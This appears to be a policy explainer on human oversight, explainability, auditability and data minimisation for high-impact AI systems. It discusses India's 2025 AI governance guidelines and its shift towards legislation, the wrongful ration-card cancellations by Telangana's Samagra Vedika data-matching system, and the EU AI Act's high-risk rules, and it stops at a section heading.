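# Human oversight, explainability, auditability and data minimisation as requirements for high-impact AI systems

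## The four requirements and the frameworks that share them

Human oversight, explainability, auditability and data minimisation are four requirements that legislators, regulators and international bodies place on high-impact AI systems. A high-impact system, called "high-risk" in European Union law, is one whose output materially affects a person's rights, safety or access to opportunities such as credit, work or benefits. Because the category depends on a system's use rather than its technical power, it includes a simple scoring model used to decide who gets a mortgage but excludes a far more capable model used to suggest films. The duties fall on the provider, which develops the system or puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. A bank that builds and uses its own credit model is both provider and deployer.

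A loan refusal can show what the requirements do. Suppose a shopkeeper asks a bank for 300,000 rupees to buy stock. The bank's model uses the application and a credit file to estimate a 24 per cent chance of default, and rejects the application because the bank's limit is 15 per cent. The shopkeeper gets a text message saying the application was "unsuccessful". The estimate is wrong because the credit file includes a missed repayment by someone else with the same name.

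Human oversight gives the shopkeeper someone to ask, a loan officer with the power to reopen the file, request a bank statement and reverse the refusal. It gives the regulator a person who answers for the decision, and an override rate to monitor, which is the share of a system's recommendations that human reviewers change. A rate near zero may mean that the model is excellent or that reviewers are not really checking its recommendations.

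If the bank can also explain the refusal, the shopkeeper learns that the biggest factor was a missed repayment in March, and can dispute it, knowing that no repayment was missed. The officer knows what to check, and the regulator can examine whether the bank may lawfully use that factor and whether another factor, such as postcode, is acting as a proxy for religion or caste.

Auditability matters most when time has passed. Suppose the shopkeeper complains six months later, after the bank has replaced the model. If the bank kept the inputs, the model version, the score, the limit and the officer's action, it can reconstruct what happened, and the officer can show what information they had. The regulator can search ten thousand such records for patterns that no single case would reveal, such as refusals that cluster in one district or a credit bureau that keeps mixing up people who share a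 name.

Data minimisation takes effect earlier than the other requirements, before anyone has applied. The bank never collected the shopkeeper's phone contacts or location history, so errors in that data could not hurt the application and the bank had none of it to lose to thieves. The officer has fewer fields to read, and the regulator can check each one against a stated purpose.

### Definitions, and how the requirements depend on one another

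Human oversight means arrangements that let a competent person understand, question, override or stop an AI system. Practitioners distinguish three positions for that person. A human in the loop approves each decision, as when the officer signs every refusal. A human on the loop monitors the system and can step in, as when a manager watches the day's refusals and can suspend the model. A human in command decides whether and how the organisation uses the system; in a bank, the board decides this. The requirement protects people against machine error and against having nobody to hold responsible. Its best-known weakness is automation bias, the tendency of people to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

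Explainability is the degree to which someone can state the main factors behind a model's output in a form the audience understands. It protects the ability to contest a decision. Two or three factors in plain words will serve the shopkeeper but will be useless to the bank's model testers. An interpretable model is simple enough that its own workings serve as the explanation, such as a points table that takes off forty points for a missed repayment. For a post-hoc explanation, a separate method analyses the model's output afterwards, for example by changing one input at a time and recording how the score changes. This makes complex models usable where the law requires reasons, but the explanation is an approximation and can misdescribe the model while sounding sensible.

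Auditability means keeping enough records and giving enough access for an independent party to check how a system was built and what it did. Records are not enough without access, since a bank with complete logs but no duty to open them can be audited only by itself. Auditability serves partly the individual's interest but mostly the public's, because discrimination and systematic error show up in the pattern of decisions.

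Data minimisation requires an organisation to hold only the kinds and amount of personal data it needs for a stated purpose, and only for as long as it needs them. The rule is stricter when the purpose is narrow. "Assessing ability to repay" excludes far more data than "improving our services", which excludes almost none. Data minimisation protects privacy and reduces the damage from a leak.

Human oversight, explainability and auditability depend on each other. A reviewer who cannot see the reasons for a model's decision can do little more than agree with it or guess. Explanations are hard to trust without records, because if a bank generates one after replacing the model that refused a loan, the explanation may describe the new model. A fault found in an audit will not be corrected unless someone has the authority to act on it.

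Data minimisation is harder to reconcile with the other requirements. It helps explanation, since a model with twelve inputs is easier to explain than one with twelve hundred. But it is in tension with auditability, because an audit trail is itself a store of personal data. It also makes discrimination harder to test for. To find out whether the bank refuses members of one religion more often, an auditor needs to know or estimate the applicants' religion, which the bank had no reason to ask for when it was only deciding whether to lend.

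### Where the requirements come from

Most of these requirements predate the current generation of AI. France's data protection law of 1978 barred courts from basing a judgment of someone's conduct on an automated profile, and barred administrative and private bodies from basing one on such a profile alone. It also gave people a right to know and contest the information and reasoning used in automated processing when the results were used against them. In 1980 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich democracies, issued privacy guidelines that included limits on data collection and a duty to specify its purposes. The EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995 put both the rules on automated decisions and the limits on data collection into law across the member states. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the directive in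 2018, kept both. It requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary". Auditability comes separately from accounting and bank supervision, where outsiders have long expected to inspect the books.

International bodies then restated these ideas for AI. The OECD AI Principles, which governments adopted in 2019, call for information that lets people understand an AI system's output and challenge it if it harms them, for traceability of data and decisions, and for privacy. The 2024 revision added that people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm. India is not an OECD member, but in 2019 its leader and the other G20 leaders welcomed principles drawn from the OECD's. UNESCO went further in its 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. Its principles include human oversight, transparency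 and explainability, privacy, and responsibility backed by audit, and it also recommends that people not cede life-and-death decisions to AI systems.

In India, NITI Aayog, the central government's policy think-tank, published the first comparable statement in 2021. It set out seven principles for responsible AI and tied them to constitutional rights. The principles cover safety and reliability; equality; inclusivity and non-discrimination; privacy and security; transparency; accountability; and the protection of positive human values. Under transparency, NITI Aayog asked developers to record a system's design and functioning and open them to outside scrutiny and audit as far as possible. None of the seven principles is specifically about human oversight.

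None of these AI documents is legally binding, which is probably part of why so many governments could sign up to them. Whether a refused borrower can enforce any of the four requirements therefore depends on national law, not on governments' agreement to them.

### India's guidelines of 2025

India's central government has so far preferred guidance to legislation. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) appointed a drafting committee in July 2025 and released the committee's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) on 5 November. The committee adapted its seven principles, or "sutras", from an August 2025 report for the financial sector by a committee of the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank. The principles are trust; people first; innovation over restraint; fairness and equity; accountability; understandable by design; and safety, resilience and sustainability.

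Two of the sutras correspond closely to requirements defined above. "People First" says that humans should have final control over AI systems "as far as possible", and treats human oversight as essential to accountability. "Understandable by Design" calls for clear explanations to users and regulators as a core feature of the design, though only "to the extent technically feasible". A bank that has chosen a model too complex to explain could use this qualifier to say that explanation was not feasible, without addressing whether it should have chosen that model. Auditability has no sutra of its own, but in the chapter on risk the committee wants audit trails, regular monitoring and testing, and reporting protocols, especially in critical sectors.

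Data minimisation is not among the seven. The committee leaves it to India's data protection act, and lists as unsettled whether limits on collection and purpose are "compatible with how modern AI systems operate". The question is fair for a general-purpose model, because its developer cannot list every later use when collecting the training data, but it is much weaker for a credit model, whose purpose is easy to state.

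"Innovation over Restraint" gives responsible innovation priority over caution when all other things are equal. They seldom are, so the principle settles few cases by itself. It does suggest that a regulator who wants to restrict a system must make the argument for doing so when there is little evidence of harm.

In 2025 the committee thought India needed no separate AI law "at this stage", because existing laws on information technology, data protection, consumer protection and crime already covered many of the risks, provided that regulators enforced them consistently and on time. It still wanted a review to find gaps. For example, it asked for a fresh look at the law that forbids using prenatal diagnosis to select a child's sex, because someone could misuse AI models that analyse radiology images to learn the sex of a foetus.

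For the rest, the committee relies on voluntary measures such as codes of practice, technical standards and self-certification. The argument for them is that firms can adopt them quickly and change them as risks change, and that the experience gives regulators evidence for writing binding rules later. The committee expects some measures to become mandatory as the industry matures. It also wants the safeguards to scale with risk, so a low-risk application might need only transparency reports and a complaints channel, while a high-risk one in health or finance would need more. Firms that adopt the voluntary measures might get access to regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials with some legal relief), technical help or a government endorsement.

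This gives the shopkeeper little protection. A lender that ignores a voluntary code loses an endorsement, but the borrower gains no claim against it. The committee saw this gap and proposed other pressures, including published impact assessments, monitoring by competitors and civil society, and hearings before regulators and parliamentary bodies. These may well work on a large bank with a reputation to protect. They look weaker against a small lending app, and weaker still against a welfare department, which has no competitors to report it. The committee's recommendations do use stronger verbs, "require" for human oversight and "mandate" for grievance mechanisms, but recommendations cannot make either compulsory.

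The committee wants a human in the loop at "critical decision points", where appropriate, so that a person can review, override or supplement an AI output before it does harm. It acknowledges that direct human oversight is ineffective in some settings, such as high-speed algorithmic trading, where machines place orders too quickly for a person to approve them. In such settings, it suggests circuit breakers (automatic rules that halt activity when it crosses a set limit), automated checks and constraints built into the system.

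That concession applies beyond trading. High volume can make human review ineffective, just as speed can. An officer who has four hundred refusals to clear before the evening is in the loop only formally. It is also not obvious which decision points are critical. The shopkeeper would certainly say that a refusal is one, but a bank that handles thousands of applications a day might prefer to send only the cases near the limit to a human reviewer. The shopkeeper's case, at 24 per cent against a limit of 15, would not be among them.

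### Binding and voluntary rules compared

Elsewhere, more of these requirements are law. The EU's AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act impose duties on both private companies and public bodies. In the United States, a memorandum from the White House budget office binds federal agencies when they use high-impact AI, while private lenders are covered by other laws. The table shows the general rules for high-impact systems and mentions sector-specific rules only in notes. "Binding" means that a legal instrument imposes the duty, even if no one can enforce it yet, because several of these regimes come into force in stages or begin with a grace period.

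| Requirement | India | European Union | South Korea | US federal government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | Voluntary | Binding (AI Act) | Binding (AI Basic Act) | Binding on agencies |
| Explainability | Voluntary | Binding (AI Act, GDPR) | Binding, where technically feasible (AI Basic Act) | Absent as a general duty; credit law obliges lenders to give reasons |
| Auditability | Voluntary | Binding (AI Act) | Binding (AI Basic Act) | Binding on agencies |
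| Data minimisation | Binding, in stages (data protection act) | Binding (GDPR) | Binding (privacy law) | Binding on agencies (Privacy Act) |

India's column is unusual because the only requirement backed by a statute, data minimisation, is the one whose fit with modern AI the drafting committee questioned. The government notified the rules under that statute, the data protection act, in November 2025, and *Technology Law & Policy 2026*, by the law firm Nishith Desai Associates, describes a phased start that runs until May 2027.

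### India's turn towards a law

The government held to the committee's position for about half a year. On 19 December 2025, it told the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of Parliament, that the framework could rely on existing laws and sector regulators and that India did not need a single cross-sector law at that stage, according to EconoTimes in *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026).

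The binding rules that did appear in early 2026 amended India's Information Technology Rules to cover synthetic content such as deepfakes. According to *AI laws and regulation in India*, by the law firm CMS, online platforms have had to label AI-generated material and embed identifiers in it since 20 February. They must also take down such content within three hours when a court or competent authority flags it. These duties apply only to online content, so they do not help someone whose loan application was rejected by an AI model.

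The government changed its mind in the summer. In June the minister for electronics and information technology, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that the existing information technology law was written long before the rise of AI and that India might need a new framework. Later that month Anshu (2026) wrote in a Hindi-language report for Business Standard that a bill might reach Parliament before the end of the year, together with a risk framework that would give the central government legal authority to hold someone accountable when an AI tool breaks the rules. On 3 July the ministry's most senior civil servant, S. Krishnan, agreed that the time had probably come for separate legislation. Krishnan said in The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026) that existing provisions had coped with the early worries about deepfakes, and that the ministry would prepare a draft but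 could not promise a date. Within a week Krishnan said that drafting and talks with interested groups would begin. *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* (2026), published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, interprets this step as a test of whether India's largely technology-neutral laws are enough.

US policy is part of the explanation. Later in July, Krishnan pointed out in IANS's *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus* (2026) that the United States, which had been the loudest opponent of AI regulation, was now restricting access to certain frontier models, the most capable systems of the day.

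On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within thirty days. Business Standard's *Govt to release draft AI regulation paper within 30 days* (2026) lists the minister's themes as safety and security, a "human-first approach", skills, inclusion and limits on harm. Only human oversight is recognisable there among the four requirements. Vaishnaw also said that industry would have to do most of the regulating, and that a law could not regulate AI without technical measures. The minister had made the same point about technical solutions a year earlier, in NDTV's *India will have deepfake regulations very soon* (2025), so the interest in a statute seems to add to the old approach rather than replace it. Under a plan announced the same day as the consultation paper, the government will draw up a list of approved companies, and only those companies will be able to bid for AI projects in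 central and state departments. This could matter sooner than any bill, because the conditions for joining the list could in principle include explanations and audit access, and they would apply to the systems that decide on welfare.

Vaishnaw made the clearest statement on 23 October, saying that AI's risks had crossed a threshold and a law was now needed (Hindustan Times, *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law*, 2026). EconoTimes reported that the minister also said at the event that human oversight should extend across AI systems and the ways people use them. Vaishnaw named banking, finance and insurance among the sectors adopting AI fastest, but set out no draft obligations for them and did not explain the change of position.

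The thirty days ended in early November. The consultation paper had still not appeared on 6 December, and Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) linked the delay to worldwide concern over AI and encryption. If frontier models and their security are delaying the draft, they may also dominate it, and a law on that subject could change little about how refused borrowers are treated. Parliament next sits for ten days from 21 December, according to Outlook India's *Parliament To Meet For 10 Days In Winter Session From Dec 21*. With no consultation paper published, a bill in 2026 looks very unlikely.

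## Telangana's Samagra Vedika: welfare refused by a data-matching system

The southern state of Telangana had been using software to judge welfare claims for a decade while India's central government was still deciding whether AI needed its own law. The system, Samagra Vedika, combines records from as many as 30 government databases into a profile of each resident. The private company Posidex Technologies developed it, and the Hyderabad police were the first to use it, in 2016, to profile people of interest. The state tried it on food rations the same year and was using it in most welfare schemes by 2018. India's finance ministry praised it in an annual economic survey, and Haryana, Karnataka and other states have built similar systems.

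Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India's Telangana* (2024), an investigation by Al Jazeera and The Reporters' Collective, a group of Indian journalists, gives the fullest account of what Samagra Vedika did to ration claims. A ration card lets a poor family buy rice at one rupee a kilogram, against a market price of about 40. To qualify, a family must earn less than 200,000 rupees a year in a city or 150,000 in the countryside, and nobody in it may own a four-wheeled vehicle, hold a regular job or run a business such as a shop. Officials used to check this through home visits and documents. Samagra Vedika instead searches other departments' records, and tags the claimant as ineligible if it finds someone in them who matches the claimant closely enough and breaks one of the rules.

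Bismillah Bee, a 67-year-old widow in Hyderabad, peels garlic for a living. The state cancelled her card in 2016, left her renewal application unanswered for four years, and refused it in 2021 on the grounds that the family owned a car. The software had wrongly matched Bee's husband, a rickshaw puller named Syed Ali, to a car owner named Syed Hyder Ali.

### How the matching works

The technique behind the mistake is entity resolution, which finds records in different databases that refer to the same person or household. It would hardly be needed if every database held the same identity number, but Telangana promoted its system as working without one. In October 2018, weeks after the Supreme Court restricted the uses of Aadhaar, India's biometric identity number, the state's top IT official, Jayesh Ranjan, offered the system to the central government. He described it as working "without depending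 on any unique ID" in an email that a reporter obtained for HuffPost India's *Telangana Offered Its Own 360 Degree Citizen Tracking System To Modi Govt* (2020). The software therefore relies mainly on names and addresses, which clerks spell differently from one office to the next.

Amnesty International (2024) set out the usual steps in a technical account of the system. The software first cleans the records and sorts them into blocks of plausible matches, for example everyone in one district whose surname starts with the same letters. Blocking is necessary because Telangana had more than 380 million records, and comparing every pair would take about 72 quadrillion comparisons. Within a block, the software compares pairs of records field by field, scores their similarity, and treats them as a match if the score passes a threshold. It then clusters the matching records into one profile. Amnesty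 International concluded from the state's presentation to the World Bank that the fields probably include name, address, date of birth, phone number and father's name. The field weights and the threshold are not public.

An invented case shows how this can go wrong. The ration database lists Mohd Yusuf, a labourer at house 9-4-77, born on 1 January 1968. The vehicle register lists Mohammed Yusuf Khan at house 9-4-71, with the same date of birth, because neither man knew his birthday and a clerk entered 1 January for both. Suppose the software scores the names as 0.85 alike, the addresses as 0.90 and the dates as 1.00, and gives them weights of 50, 30 and 20 per cent:

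0.5 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 1.00 = 0.895

With a threshold of 0.88, the software merges the two men's records and wrongly lists the labourer's household as owning a car. If the car owner's record also matches a property tax record, clustering may attribute a house to the labourer too, although nothing in the ration record resembles the tax record.

Raising the threshold to 0.90 would save the labourer's card, but it would also let through a real car owner who claims rations under a shortened name and scores 0.89 against their own vehicle record. Any threshold trades wrongful refusals against missed fraud. Amnesty International pointed out that a state that bought the software to save money has a reason to prefer wrongful refusals to missed fraud.

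A small error rate affects many families at this scale. Telangana had 10,542,188 ration cards covering 33,996,239 people in July 2026, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Ration Card e-KYC Mandatory by July 31; No Deadline Extension Yet*. If the software wrongly recorded a disqualifying asset for 0.5 per cent of 10 million households, 50,000 households would lose their food rations. That is about 160,000 people, at the average of 3.2 per card.

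The same 0.5 per cent error rate can mean that a large share of refusals are wrong. Suppose 200,000 of the 10 million households own cars and the software identifies 90 per cent of them. It then makes 180,000 correct refusals and 49,000 wrong ones (0.5 per cent of the other 9.8 million). More than one refusal in five is a mistake, although the software has classified over 99 per cent of households correctly.

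### What the courts ordered and what the re-check found

S.Q. Masood, an activist with the Hyderabad non-profit ASEEM, challenged the cancellations in the state's High Court in April 2020, during the pandemic lockdown. In May the court told the state to reissue cards that it had deactivated without notice. Two of the families in the petition were still waiting in August, according to The Caravan's *Cancelled ration cards deprived Telangana’s poor of food rations amid lockdown* (2020). In March 2021 the High Court dismissed the case because the lockdown was over, and Masood appealed.

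On 27 April 2022, in *S Q Masood versus State of Telangana & Ors*, two judges of the Supreme Court of India ordered the state to carry out field verification of all the ration cards it had cancelled under central government directives of 2016. They also told it to consider any cardholder's representation without undue delay. The state's most senior civil servant had to explain on affidavit what field checks, "if done", had come before the cancellations. The two-page order does not mention an algorithm, although The News Minute reported that the hearing concerned cards the state had cancelled on the basis of one.

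The table gives the available counts. The first two come from a June 2020 state affidavit that The Caravan reported, and the other three come from the Pulitzer Center article.

| Count | What it counts | As a share |
|---|---|---|
| 1,861,171 | Ration cards cancelled since 2014 | |
| 1,171,000 | Cards cancelled in 2014 alone | 63% of all cancellations |
| 491,899 | Applications for re-verification | Equal to 26% of all cancellations |
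| 205,734 | Applications processed by July 2022 | 42% of applications |
| 15,471 | Applications approved | 7.5% of those processed |

Samagra Vedika could have played a part in at most about 690,000 of the 1.86 million cancellations, and it is unclear in how many it did. News reports often blame the software for all of them, but nearly two-thirds came two years before it existed. Many of the later ones had other causes, such as duplicate Aadhaar numbers, or cards on which nobody had drawn rations for six months. Two families in that last group said they had tried to draw rations, but the shop's fingerprint reader did not recognise them.

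The reporters concluded from the last row that the state had wrongly rejected at least 7.5 per cent of the cards, but that figure is the share of processed applications that succeeded. The share of all cancelled cards that were wrongly cancelled could be lower, because families who apply again are probably more likely to be eligible than families who do not. It could also be higher, because some families will not have known that they could apply, and an official who checks an application against the same databases may repeat the original mistake. Some of the 15,471 may also have lost their cards because of a faulty fingerprint reader rather than a false match. The figure is good evidence that the state took food from thousands of families who qualified for it, but it does not measure the software's error rate.

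The re-check was also incomplete. More than half of the applications were still pending in July 2022, and no later figures were public when the investigation appeared eighteen months later. Masood gave a higher total in South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024), saying the state had told the Supreme Court that about a million people had applied again.

### What the four requirements would have caught

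Samagra Vedika's rules provided for human oversight by requiring physical verification and letting officials overrule the software if they gave reasons and evidence. Refusal was the easier choice because officials who agreed with the software didn't have to justify their decision. Those who overruled a match also risked blame if the family did turn out to own a car. Automation bias, which researchers have measured in experiments elsewhere, may also have contributed, though these incentives alone could explain why officials accepted the software's matches.

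In practice, many officials seem not to have checked the software's decisions. *How We Investigated Welfare Algorithms in India (Part II)* (Tapasya, 2024) reports that officials interviewed in the three states it covered followed the decision on their screens and looked into a case only when someone filed a grievance. Local staff said that benefits stopped at state level as soon as the software there found a person ineligible, so the staff best placed to visit the home got involved only after the family had lost its food. If the burden of proof had been on officials to justify refusing a family the software had tagged, a single visit would have caught the error in Bee's case.

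Bee did get a reason for the refusal, possession of a four-wheeler, but it was useless by itself because nobody can prove that they do not own an unspecified car. The case moved forward only when ASEEM helped Bee find the vehicle's registration number and, through it, the real owner. An explanation that named the matched record would have shown the error on the day of the refusal, without any mention of weights or thresholds. Officials later accepted that the match was wrong but refused the application again, saying that the family's income was too high, which the reporters found to be untrue. A rule that binds the state to the reasons it first gives would make it harder to refuse an application again on new grounds.

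The Supreme Court petition lists at least six other women to whom the state refused welfare, giving no reason or a wrong one. An official admitted to The Caravan that the department had not sent the notices the law required, saying that sending them was "not practical" with hundreds of thousands of cancellations. Families instead learned of the cancellations at the ration shop.

Outsiders could inspect almost none of the system. When the reporters used India's freedom of information law to request the source code and data formats, the state's IT department refused because the company had "rights over" them. The law protects trade secrets but lets an authority disclose them when the public interest is greater, and Amnesty International noted that the department never weighed the public interest. Amnesty International's researchers then planned to buy access to EntityMatch, the general Posidex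 product underneath Samagra Vedika, and test which records of invented people it merged. They gave up after a year's work because the software cost too much.

An inspector with the right to see case files could still have audited this system without the source code, by drawing 1,000 refusals at random and sending someone to each address. If 7.5 per cent of refusals were wrong, the sample would have estimated that rate to within about 1.6 percentage points, at far less cost than re-verifying every cancelled card. It would also have covered the families who never complained, most of whom the court's re-check missed.

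A data minimisation requirement would have made the state justify using 30 databases to assess a ration claim, when the eligibility rules concern income, vehicles, jobs and businesses. The HuffPost India reporter watched an official type in the names of a well-known sportsperson and their father. Within seconds, the screen showed twelve linked records, including exam details, passport information and vehicles. The system had also inferred a sibling whom the family had never declared to the government.

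G.T. Venkateshwar Rao, the state's commissioner for electronic services, told the reporter that the system used only a small part of the available data, followed data minimisation and kept an audit trail of its users. That trail might reveal an official snooping on a neighbour, but not that the software had linked someone to a car they didn't own. Rao also said that the state did not need people's consent because departments had already collected the data. But each department had collected it for its own purpose, and the police, revenue collectors and welfare offices all came to use the combined profiles. India had no general data protection law at the time, and the one it has since passed contains exemptions for the state.

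Using fewer databases would also have reduced errors. If each database wrongly links 0.5 per cent of households to something disqualifying, and the errors are independent, ten databases together wrongly link 4.9 per cent. But more information can also prevent false matches. A father's name or phone number in both records might have distinguished the two Yusufs. This justifies keeping more identifying fields in the few databases relevant to the claim, but not adding exam results.

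### The state's defence

Under the old system, corrupt officials diverted subsidised food, and some people lied about their identity or income. Ranjan told the reporters that in-person checks had depended on officials' discretion and led to corruption, and that Samagra Vedika had made the process transparent and accountable. Rao argued that false claims kept eligible people from getting help. Corruption and false claims are reasonable grounds for cross-checks. The evidence does not show whether the old inspectors wrongly refused more or fewer families than the software did.

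Posidex says the system can save a state a few hundred crore rupees a year (one crore is ten million) by finding leakages. Neither the company nor the state has published data to support this. Benefits refused by mistake also count as savings in the state's accounts unless somebody corrects the error. A family that loses 12 kilograms of rice a month this way has to spend about 5,600 rupees more a year to buy it at the market price.

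The state's accuracy claims do not resolve the complaint either. The state has said that it tags a house or vehicle to the wrong person in less than five per cent of all cases and has corrected most of those errors, but it is unclear what counts as a case. If each household is a case, five per cent of 10 million households is half a million. After the investigation appeared, Ranjan told South First that the software now filtered out up to 95 per cent of spurious applications, up from 84 per cent. That figure leaves out the genuine applications that the software also rejects, so it would be 100 per cent for a system that refused everybody.

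Ranjan added that the reporters had found only "a single case" of a genuine applicant losing out, but they had visited three of the roughly ten families listed in a petition and confirmed that the software had wrongly tagged all three.

Field checks are the strongest part of the defence, because a visit would correct most false matches. Ranjan said that departments had verified the system's results in the field and that officials checked in person when it missed genuine beneficiaries. Officials did correct some errors. One woman named in Masood's petition got a new card in May 2020 after they re-verified her case. But the visits seem to have come after complaints, if at all. Bee said that nobody had come to the house. The Hans India's *Hyderabad* reports that officials rejected 106,818 applications in a single July, and a fact-finding team from ASEEM and a lawyers' group describes refusals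 without any field check. An unnamed official replied that the applicants were ineligible for various reasons, and that many had migrated and their details were unclear. Officials should visit a family whose details are unclear before refusing its application.

### Developments since the investigation

The state had also refused the application of Maher Bee, a Hyderabad woman, over a car her family did not own. In November 2023 the High Court found her eligible for a card whenever the state next issued them. A new state government took office the following month. It invited applications, and South First reported in January 2024 that it was using the same software to vet them.

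Telangana issued new cards in 2025, for the first time in ten years. According to Deccan Chronicle, the civil supplies department this time told officials to use detailed field surveys, and they examined applications ward by ward before senior officials approved them. Murthy (2025), in *Telangana*, reports official figures from July of that year showing 369,095 approvals and 16,391 rejections out of more than 2.8 million applications. Officials had therefore approved about 96 per cent of the applications they had decided, compared with only 7.5 per cent in the court-ordered re-check. The two groups of applicants differ, and officials may have decided the easy cases first, so the difference cannot be attributed to the field surveys alone.

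Ration cards covered about 28 million people in 2020 and 34 million by July 2026. The people added probably include families the state had removed, but the totals do not show how many. In August the state began replacing the cards with QR-coded ones, according to Hindustan Times' *Telangana CM Reddy launches smart ration cards for 10.5 million families* (2026).

In May 2026, however, the chief minister, A. Revanth Reddy, ordered a "unified card" that would hold each person's benefits from every department. Telangana Today's *Unified Card for every citizen of Telangana to track welfare benefits* (2026) reports that the plan includes AI-based profiling of beneficiaries, data from a survey of caste and political affiliation, and possibly a state identity number. An identity number might reduce false matches, but it would make every other kind of linking easier. Reddy also wants AI to cut delays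 and "eliminate human interface". Officials' discretion did lead to corruption, but an official's visit was also the most likely way for a family like Bee's to get a wrong match corrected. Amsterdam, by contrast, piloted its welfare model before deciding whether to adopt it.

In July ASEEM and the Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group, asked Reddy to halt the plan. South First's *Rights organisations want Telangana to drop ‘illegal’ unified card plan* (2026) lists their demands, which include a public audit of Samagra Vedika, suspension of its use until a law governs it, and human review before the state denies anyone a benefit. They also asked the state to carry out the field verification that the Supreme Court had ordered four years earlier.

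## The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the kind of law that the rights groups in Telangana wanted. It bans a few uses of AI, requires labels on some AI-generated content, and sets its most detailed rules for high-risk systems. Employers and banks do not have to follow those rules yet, because in the summer of 2026 the EU postponed them until December 2027.

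### How a system becomes high-risk

Under Article 6 of the Act, AI is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, such as a lift or a medical device, for which EU law requires an independent assessment. Stand-alone software is high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Essential services include credit scoring and decisions on welfare, so the list would cover both the shopkeeper's loan and Bismillah Bee's ration card.

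It would cover them only if the software counts as AI. The Act's definition requires that a system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a law firm's marked-up copy of the current text). Software that scores how alike two records are probably meets this test, but a query that looks up one identity number in a vehicle register probably does not. A family can lose its rations just as easily through such a query if the register is wrong.

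A system on the list is exempt from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk of harm, and Article 6 gives four situations in which this can apply. The system may perform a narrow procedural task, such as turning CVs into a common format. It may improve work that a person has already finished, such as the wording of interview notes. It may look for unusual patterns in past human decisions without replacing them. Or it may do preparatory work for a later assessment, such as translating applicants' certificates. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, such as one that scores job applicants. Profiling means using people's personal data to evaluate things like their finances, behaviour or performance at work.

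The provider decides whether its own system qualifies. It has to document that assessment before selling the system, register in an EU database, and show the assessment to national authorities on request (Hannes Snellman, *Chapter III*, another law firm's copy of the articles). *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), the amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, shortened the database entry to reduce costs. The provider still states which of the four conditions it relies on, for example that its hiring tool is merely preparatory, but it no longer has to summarise its reasons, so a journalist can't find them in the database.

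Providers have also had little official help in applying the exemption. The Commission had to publish guidelines with practical examples by 2 February 2026. Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance* reports that this was the second deadline the Commission missed, and Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026) still described the guidelines as a draft in June.

### One hiring tool, from design to sale

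Suppose a software company sells a tool that reads CVs and scores each applicant from 0 to 100 on how well they are likely to do the job. A parcel company buys it and receives 1,200 applications for 40 supervisor posts. Its recruiter plans to open the 100 highest-scoring applications. The software company is the provider and the parcel company is the deployer. The tool is high-risk because Annex III lists software that filters applications and evaluates candidates, and the exemption does not apply because scoring applicants is profiling.

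The provider's work starts with risk management under Article 9. The provider has to identify how the tool could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, estimate how likely and serious each harm is, and reduce it. For example, the model might learn to mark down gaps in employment, and so give lower scores to women who took time off to have children. The provider must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a recruiter rejecting everyone who scores below 60 without opening their CVs. It should remove risks through design where it can, and rely on safeguards, warnings and training for the rest. It tests the tool against measures and thresholds fixed in advance, and repeats the process as reports come in from customers.

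The Act requires the remaining risk to be acceptable but sets no numerical threshold. The provider has to judge how large a gap between men's and women's scores it can accept, within the limits of discrimination law. It may process sensitive data, under strict conditions, to look for gaps by religion or ethnicity.

Article 11 requires technical documentation before the tool goes on sale. It covers the design choices and the reasons for them, the training data, the test results and the measures for human oversight. The provider must keep it for ten years. Article 12 requires the tool to be able to log events automatically throughout its life, so that the provider and the deployer can monitor it and spot risks. For remote biometric identification, the Act lists the minimum contents of a log, including the time of each use, the database searched and the people who verified the result. The Act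 has no such list for hiring tools, so a log that leaves out the model version or the recruiter's reasons might still comply.

Under Articles 19 and 26, the provider and the deployer must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. If an applicant learns in the eighth month that people with similar CVs got interviews, the log may already have been deleted. The technical documentation will still exist, but it describes how the tool should work, and only the log records what it did with a particular application. A longer retention period would help this applicant, but the parcel company would then keep data for longer on 1,160 people it never hired.

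For hiring tools and most other uses in Annex III, no outsider has to check compliance before the sale. The provider assesses its own compliance, signs a declaration and registers the tool. After the sale, national market surveillance authorities can demand the documentation and, if other ways of checking have failed, the source code, which is far more access than anyone got in Telangana. They can also fine companies up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. Equality bodies can see the documentation too, but since the Omnibus they have to request it through the market surveillance authority, unless another law lets them go straight to the company.

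Article 13 requires instructions that let the deployer interpret the scores. The instructions must cover the tool's purpose, accuracy, known limitations and foreseeable risks, the oversight measures and, where appropriate, the tool's performance for particular groups. If the provider tested the tool only on applicants for office jobs, the parcel company should be able to learn this before using the tool to choose depot supervisors.

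If the parcel company pasted the CVs into a general-purpose chatbot instead of using the specialised tool, Article 25 would make it the provider of a high-risk system, with all the duties above. It could hardly meet them, since it does not know what data went into building the chatbot. The Omnibus obliges the original provider to share documentation and technical access with such a company, unless that provider has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. A chatbot developer can probably do that with a line in its terms of use, which would leave the parcel company responsible for a system it cannot document.

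### What the overseer must be able to do

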